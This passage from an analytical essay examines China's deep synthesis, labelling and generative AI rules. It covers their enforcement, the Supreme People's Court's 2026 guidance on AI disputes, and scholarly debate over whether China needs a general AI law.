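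### Example: a face-swap app

The Chinese app Zao went viral in 2019. It could make a face-swapped video from some selfies in about ten seconds, and WeChat soon banned users from sharing the videos, citing privacy, according to KrASIA's *Changing faces*. Suppose a company launches a similar app today using another firm's model, and a user puts a colleague's face on an actor in a film scene.

Before the launch, the app company and the model supplier must assess the security of the face-editing tool and, if the filing test applies, file their algorithms. The app store checks the assessment, the filing and the labelling materials. After the launch, the app company verifies the user's identity and prompts them to get the colleague's consent. It also screens the photo and the finished clip.

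The clip needs both kinds of label. Face swapping is on the Article 17 list, so the app company must add an explicit label to the opening frame. Under the standard, this is a text notice at the edge or corner that identifies the clip as generated or synthesised by AI. It must stay on screen for at least two seconds, and the height of its characters must be at least 5 percent of the length of the frame's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide. If the user downloads the clip, the file must keep this notice.

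For the implicit label, the app company adds a field named "AIGC" to the metadata. The field contains the value 1 for AI-generated content, the company's name or code, and a unique number for the clip.

The user then posts the clip on a video platform and must declare that AI made it. The platform also has to check the file, and the notice it adds depends on the result:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Metadata value |
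|---|---|---|
| An implicit label | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but a declaration by the user | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

A clip can therefore still carry a warning if the user strips the metadata and doesn't mention the face swap, provided the platform's software recognises it. If the software misses it and the visible notice is also gone, the clip circulates unmarked. If the clip falsely shows the colleague confessing to a theft, the app company must correct the falsehood and report it once it finds out.

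### Enforcement and compliance

Tech Monitor's *China is about to pass the world's most comprehensive law on deepfakes* found it unclear how the Communist Party would enforce the rules at scale. For a long time, there was little public evidence of how it would do so. In February 2026, when the Deep Synthesis Provisions were three years old, there was an enforcement action that Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called the first major one disclosed since labels became mandatory.

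In that action, platforms penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Later totals were larger but also covered problems other than labelling. In May, MLex (2026) reported penalties against more than 98,000 accounts, some of which had failed to cite sources or disclose fictional scenes. The 5.61 million items in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) come from a campaign that also covered violent content and harm to minors. All these figures count punishments, so they may rise when regulators inspect more, even if compliance is improving.

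Cases against companies are more informative. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China found that three ByteDance services, the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng, had not labelled AI content effectively. Reuters reported that the regulator ordered corrections and penalised those responsible, but gave no details of the penalties. ByteDance had more than a year to prepare after the final text was issued, and it is one of the companies best able to build a labelling system, so its failure suggests that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

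In September, regulators ordered a smaller firm, based in Sichuan, to take its chat and image mini-program (a small app that runs inside WeChat) offline. The mini-program had no explicit or implicit labels, its exported files carried no visible notice, and the firm had not completed a required security assessment. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) lists the Deep Synthesis Provisions among the rules the firm broke. Regulators therefore still apply the older rules directly, alongside the Labelling Measures.

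Independent measurement of AI labelling is scarce everywhere. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube under EU law, notes that there is little systematic evidence on how platforms apply AI labels. For Chinese platforms, most public evidence comes from the regulator, which reports the violations it finds but has no figure for the videos it misses.

### Competing aims and political control

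Zou's Oxford talk was subtitled "navigating security, misinformation and innovation", and conflicts between these three aims are easy to find in the rules. According to the Oxford Martin School's abstract, the authorities have wide latitude to interpret the bans on fake news and on information that could disrupt the economy or national security.

Identity checks that help the police trace a fraudster would also help them trace a satirist. An unlabelled copy is useful both to a film studio and to someone who wants to pass off a fake. The Deep Synthesis Provisions give innovation the least weight. Article 1 lists their aims as socialist values, national security, the public interest and lawful rights, and omits technological development. The Labelling Measures, by contrast, list the "healthy development" of AI as their first aim.

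Some critics see the rules chiefly as a tool of political control. *China has just implemented one of the world's strictest laws on deepfakes*, reposted by Practice Source from Tech Monitor, describes a new war on content that Beijing considers a threat to its legitimacy. It warns that a fake image of a "honey-loving bear", a reference to the Winnie-the-Pooh jokes about Xi Jinping, could now lead to prison.

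The prison claim needs qualifying, because the Provisions create no crime and Article 22 only refers to existing criminal law. The ban on political content predates the Provisions, as the 2020 rules already prohibited content that harms the honour or interests of the state. The Deep Synthesis Provisions made such bans easier to enforce by adding identity checks, screening of users' inputs, and marks that help to trace a file. In its explanation of the Labelling Measures, reproduced on zgm.cn, the regulator says labels are meant to support supervision and tracing as well as to alert the public.

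Enforcement has served both ordinary protective ends and political ones. Jiang (2025), in *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*, reports that by November 2025 platforms had punished more than 11,000 accounts for impersonation, in a campaign against sellers who used AI to mimic public figures. In June 2026 the regulator also announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to invent stories about the armed forces, including one about a pregnant woman whose husband had died on a mission. It said the stories misled the public and had damaged the military's image, China Daily (2026) reported.

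## How the generative AI measures built on both sets of rules

The Generative AI Measures came less than eight months after the Deep Synthesis Provisions and built on both those provisions and the earlier rules for recommendation algorithms. Zou and Zhang use the Measures as their main example of how China regulates AI, so the Measures are the best test of their account.

The Measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

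### Old duties and a new role

For filing and labelling, the Measures simply send providers to the older rules. Other duties have a more mixed origin:

| Duty of a chatbot provider | Article | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| File the algorithm, if the service meets the filing test | 17 | Recommendation Provisions |
| Label images, videos and similar content | 12 | Deep Synthesis Provisions |
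| Stop illegal content, report it and act against users who break the law | 14 | Similar duties in the 2020 content rules and the Deep Synthesis Provisions, plus a new duty to correct the model |
| Use lawful training data and improve its quality | 7 | Mostly new, with references to existing data and intellectual property laws |
| Answer for content as its producer | 9 | The 2020 content rules, applied to AI providers for the first time |

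Zou and Zhang find little new institutional design in the Measures. They cite the commentator X.R. Wang, who counts only two real additions: the requirements for training data and the provider's role as a content producer.

The second addition matters more for liability. Article 9 treats the company behind a generator as a content producer, whereas the Deep Synthesis Provisions had treated it much like a platform. According to Zou and Zhang, this makes the company directly liable for what its model generates, and indirectly liable if it fails to stop unlawful content from spreading.

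Zou and Zhang cite Yao and Li, who consider this double burden too heavy for a young industry, but they defend it themselves. They argue that although users write the prompts, providers train and fine-tune the models and so help determine the answers. This argument works well for a company that trained its own model, but less well for a small firm that rents someone else's through a programming interface. Article 22 counts both as providers.

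### One chatbot under three rules

Suppose a company launches a chatbot that can chat, draw pictures and suggest characters to talk to. The suggestions are personalised, so the Recommendation Provisions apply directly and users must be able to opt out of the targeting. If the chatbot also meets the filing test, Article 17 of the Measures requires the company to file with the algorithm registry.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions require the company to verify its users' identities and to screen both prompts and answers. The company must also use conspicuous labels, because the Provisions require them for chat services that simulate a person. The Measures add duties on training data and make the company responsible as a producer of the content.

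Suppose the chatbot falsely tells a user that a local builder once went to prison for fraud. Once the company finds out, the older Deep Synthesis Provisions require it to correct the falsehood. If the statement is illegal content, the newer Measures require the company to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the incident. These steps overlap heavily, but the Measures treat the company as the producer of the content, while the Provisions treat it as the operator of a service that someone used to make it.

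Zou and Zhang acknowledge this drawback of making rules one at a time, and warn of a "patchwork" of overlapping instruments until a general law is in place. The company's lawyers would have to read the 2020 content rules and the Labelling Measures too.

### Was a new rule necessary?

Tang, another scholar Zou and Zhang cite, argued that existing rules could already deal with the content risks of generative AI. Zou and Zhang reply that the large language models behind the chatbots released since ChatGPT magnified those risks well beyond what was envisaged in the Deep Synthesis Provisions. They add that policymakers had not officially explained how the two instruments fit together.

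Tang is right about scope, since the 2022 definition of deep synthesis already included question-and-answer dialogue. Zou and Zhang also give no figures or cases showing how much the risk had grown. The gaps in the earlier rules' list of duties are a better argument for a new rule. The Deep Synthesis Provisions required companies to keep training data secure, but not to make it more accurate or diverse. They also treated the user as the person who makes the content, which fits a face-swap app much better than a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction in reply to an innocent question.

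### Speed, experiment and consultation

Zou and Zhang's first argument for vertical regulation is speed. The Measures took only three months to go from draft to final text, including a month of public consultation. They also think this approach lets regulators experiment. They read "interim" in the title as implying that the Measures are temporary, so regulators can learn from them before committing to a higher-level law. They take this "iterative" model from Sheehan, and they cite Migliorini and Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who is not Zou's co-author, for the terms "adaptive" and "highly reactive".

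Three years of practice support part of this, as regulators have kept adding rules. The CAC followed the Measures with the Labelling Measures, and in December 2025 it published draft "interim measures" for AI services that imitate human personalities. Other agencies have joined in. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration released draft opinions on data for AI, with twelve measures on issues such as the lawful use of training data and liability when data change hands, Xinhua reported. In the draft, the agency promises to keep improving the rules as new kinds of business raise new problems.

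But regulators have iterated almost entirely by adding to the rules. The Measures kept their "interim" title and were still the basis for filing chatbots in 2026. An experiment should also end with an evaluation, and Zou and Zhang do not identify a published one. The evidence so far fits their warning about a patchwork at least as well as their hope that regulators would learn and then consolidate the rules.

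Zou and Zhang describe consultation as the other strength. The April draft covered more than services offered to the public, and gave providers three months to fine-tune a model after discovering unlawful content. The final text covers only those services and drops the deadline. They take these changes as evidence that Chinese rulemaking is less top-down than outsiders assume, and that companies, academics and journalists can influence it.

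The final measures were easier on industry than the draft, but comparing the two texts does not show who brought about the change. Officials had their own reasons to soften the rules. Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the economy had slumped since early 2023 and that the government was trying to restore business confidence.

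### Safe harbours and the 2026 court opinion

Zou and Zhang recommend several changes, one of which has since partly come about. They would keep providers responsible as content producers but add "safe harbours", an idea they take from Shen. Their example is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects internet companies from claims over users' uploads if they meet certain conditions, such as promptly removing infringing material after a valid notice.

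The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, included a similar rule in guidance for judges that it issued on 7 September 2026, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). Article 7 covers AI-generated content that violates someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. The provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the system from generating the content. The notice must include initial evidence and the victim's real identity.

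The builder in the earlier example would therefore write to the chatbot company first. He could sue the company if it ignored him, but he would probably have no claim for damages against it if it promptly blocked the false story.

Under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, an internet company that knew or should have known about a user's infringement and did nothing shares the user's liability, even if it received no notice. The opinion has no separate article on this, but the court's adjudication committee said judges might still apply the rule to AI companies, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

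The court reached this result by analogy. Its drafters reasoned that infringement through generative AI closely resembles older kinds of online infringement, so a rule for internet platforms could apply to it. Zou and Zhang instead start from the observation that an AI provider, unlike a platform, helps to make the content.

The court's safe harbour is also narrower than the one they proposed. They wanted an exemption within the Measures, which regulators enforce, but the opinion guides judges in civil cases and leaves Article 9 of the Measures unchanged. A company could remove the false story in time to avoid damages and still face a penalty from the CAC for producing it.

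### Civil claims and the division of responsibility

Zou and Zhang also criticise the Measures for relying on administrative sanctions, such as warnings and orders to correct a problem. They find no provisions in the Measures on how private parties can sue providers, and note that Chinese law lacked rules on damages and the burden of proof for harm caused by AI. They contrast this with the European Union's proposed AI liability directive, though the European Commission said in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

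Chinese courts have since filled part of the gap with existing law. In June 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right, and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if the address was wrong. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the court's approach as fault-based and in line with the Measures. People's Court Daily reports that in another case, a court held a provider liable after its chatbot invented a criminal charge.

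The September opinion applies a fault rule wherever no statute provides otherwise. Under this rule, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what precautions were technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. Victims of deepfakes can also ask for an injunction before the damage becomes irreparable.

Under the opinion's rules on the burden of proof in copyright cases, the copyright holder must first show that the AI system generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). This addresses Zou and Zhang's concern about opaque systems, because the developer holds the evidence. Because opinion was too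 divided, the court left open two larger copyright questions: whether AI output can have copyright at all, and how to treat training on works without permission.

Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, describes the opinion as adapting existing law to AI without building a new system. This fits the court's explanation that China has no dedicated AI law and that judges should make full use of the laws they have. This approach also limits how far the opinion can advance Zou and Zhang's programme, since a court cannot rewrite the CAC's rules.

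Zou and Zhang made two further proposals about who should be responsible. One was to give users more responsibility, depending on how much they contribute to the content and what they intend to do with it. The opinion partly does this by making users liable if they maliciously prompt a system into generating infringing content, but it does not create the proposed graded scale.

The other was to separate companies that develop foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) from those that offer applications. Zou and Zhang would give model developers room to experiment and supervise application providers more closely, while giving those providers safe harbours. The court has accepted the need for a distinction, and tells judges to divide responsibility reasonably between developers, providers and users, and to consider whether a model is general or specialised, open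 or closed. People's Court Daily reports that developers may escape liability if they offer code modules free as open source and disclose the modules' functions and safety risks.

In practice, regulators have separated models from applications, as Zou and Zhang wanted, but they put the heavier filing procedure on models instead of applications. An application that calls an already filed model can use the simpler local registration. This makes some sense if the main worry is what a model might generate, because one check on the model covers every application that uses it.

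### The general AI law

Zou and Zhang want a general AI law to connect the existing rules, fill gaps such as the unclear legal effect of algorithm filing, and define each party's liability and the routes to compensation. When they wrote, an AI law was on the State Council's 2023 legislative plan, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had published a model draft. They expected the legislative process to take a few years.

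That forecast was sensible, as China still had no national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin. Officials have come to sound more favourable to such a law, though some more than others. In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, promised more research on AI legislation, whereas he named a financial law and several others as laws the committee planned to write that year, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up the legislative process for an AI law.

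On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official from the same agency, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law that would draw on China's experience of governing AI so far, and faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. If that plan holds, the general law will sit above a growing set of narrow rules rather than replace them. The integration Zou and Zhang want would then depend on whether the law's drafters reconcile the definitions in those rules, starting with who counts as a producer.

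Meanwhile, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, as Chambers notes. Since 1 January 2026, the law has included an article committing the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen safety supervision. The article gives AI governance a basis in national law, but it sets out policy and does not settle the questions about liability or filing.

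### Balance, or a signal to industry?

Zou and Zhang read the Measures as an attempt to balance development and security. They observe that policy statements consistently put development first, and that the final text cites the law on scientific and technological progress as part of its legal basis. They also quote Liming Wang, a prominent Chinese law professor, who says that falling behind technologically is the greatest danger for China. But they find that many provisions favour security, especially those on content.

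Angela Zhang argues that the Measures and various local AI laws give the public little protection. In her view, they serve mainly to signal to companies and investors that the state wants the industry to grow, and to help coordinate the officials and firms involved. She argues that the Chinese government has little reason to restrain AI companies because, besides making AI policy, it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. US limits on chip exports give it even less reason to do so. She warns that leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage but leave the rules lagging behind the technology, resulting in accidents or even disasters.

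Both accounts describe a state that is strict about political content and relaxed about much else, though they differ over whether to call this a balance. Angela Zhang accepts that fear of losing control over public discourse drove China's early rules. She also describes the security assessment that some chatbots need before launch as a licensing requirement that no other country had.

Later events somewhat weaken her claim about protection, which she made before the Labelling Measures and the court opinion. People in China can now demand that a provider stop generating a false story, seek an injunction against a deepfake, or claim punitive damages when a seller defrauds them with an AI imitation of a celebrity. But most of these remedies come from the Civil Code and consumer law, so her claim still looks largely right about the Generative AI Measures alone.

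Writing alone, Zou has made the positive case more strongly. In March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with cheap and capable models, TechCentral republished an article by Zou from The Conversation. The version on UNSW's site, *DeepSeek has accelerated the race for global AI dominance*, attributes a distinctly Chinese approach to "strategic investment, efficient innovation, and careful regulatory oversight". It notes that the 2023 rules exempt enterprise use and research, which "allows for some unrestricted innovation".

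The exemption exists, but the article does not show that it helped DeepSeek. Zou also describes state funding, large domestic datasets, open-source development and an expansion of AI education, any of which might have mattered more. Angela Zhang could cite the same exemption as evidence of leniency. The summary of Zou's handbook chapter, which appeared online five months later, is more cautious. It says that "tensions" between the aims of the Measures make implementation significantly harder.

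### What other countries could borrow

Zou ends the DeepSeek article by saying that China's model offers important lessons for other countries, but doesn't specify them. In their joint article, Zou and Zhang agree with Sheehan that American and other policymakers can learn from China's rules despite the difference in political systems. They think other countries could use China's targeted, adaptive approach, along with algorithm disclosure, labels for AI-generated content and technical standards.

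Labels are the easiest of these to transfer, and Zou and Zhang point out that the EU had already adopted some labelling requirements. A registry is harder because China decides who must file based on a service's power to shape opinion or mobilise people, which elsewhere could look like registering politically influential speech. A government could, however, require companies to describe their algorithms without copying that test. The producer rule in Article 9 would be harder still to adopt, because it subjects chatbot companies to content duties that include upholding "core socialist values".

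Zou and Zhang concede that China's model "may not be easily adaptable" in places with more open information environments. They do not say which parts would fail there. The tools they recommend can all work without political censorship, but in China the same agency runs the registry, writes the labelling rules and decides what people may say online.
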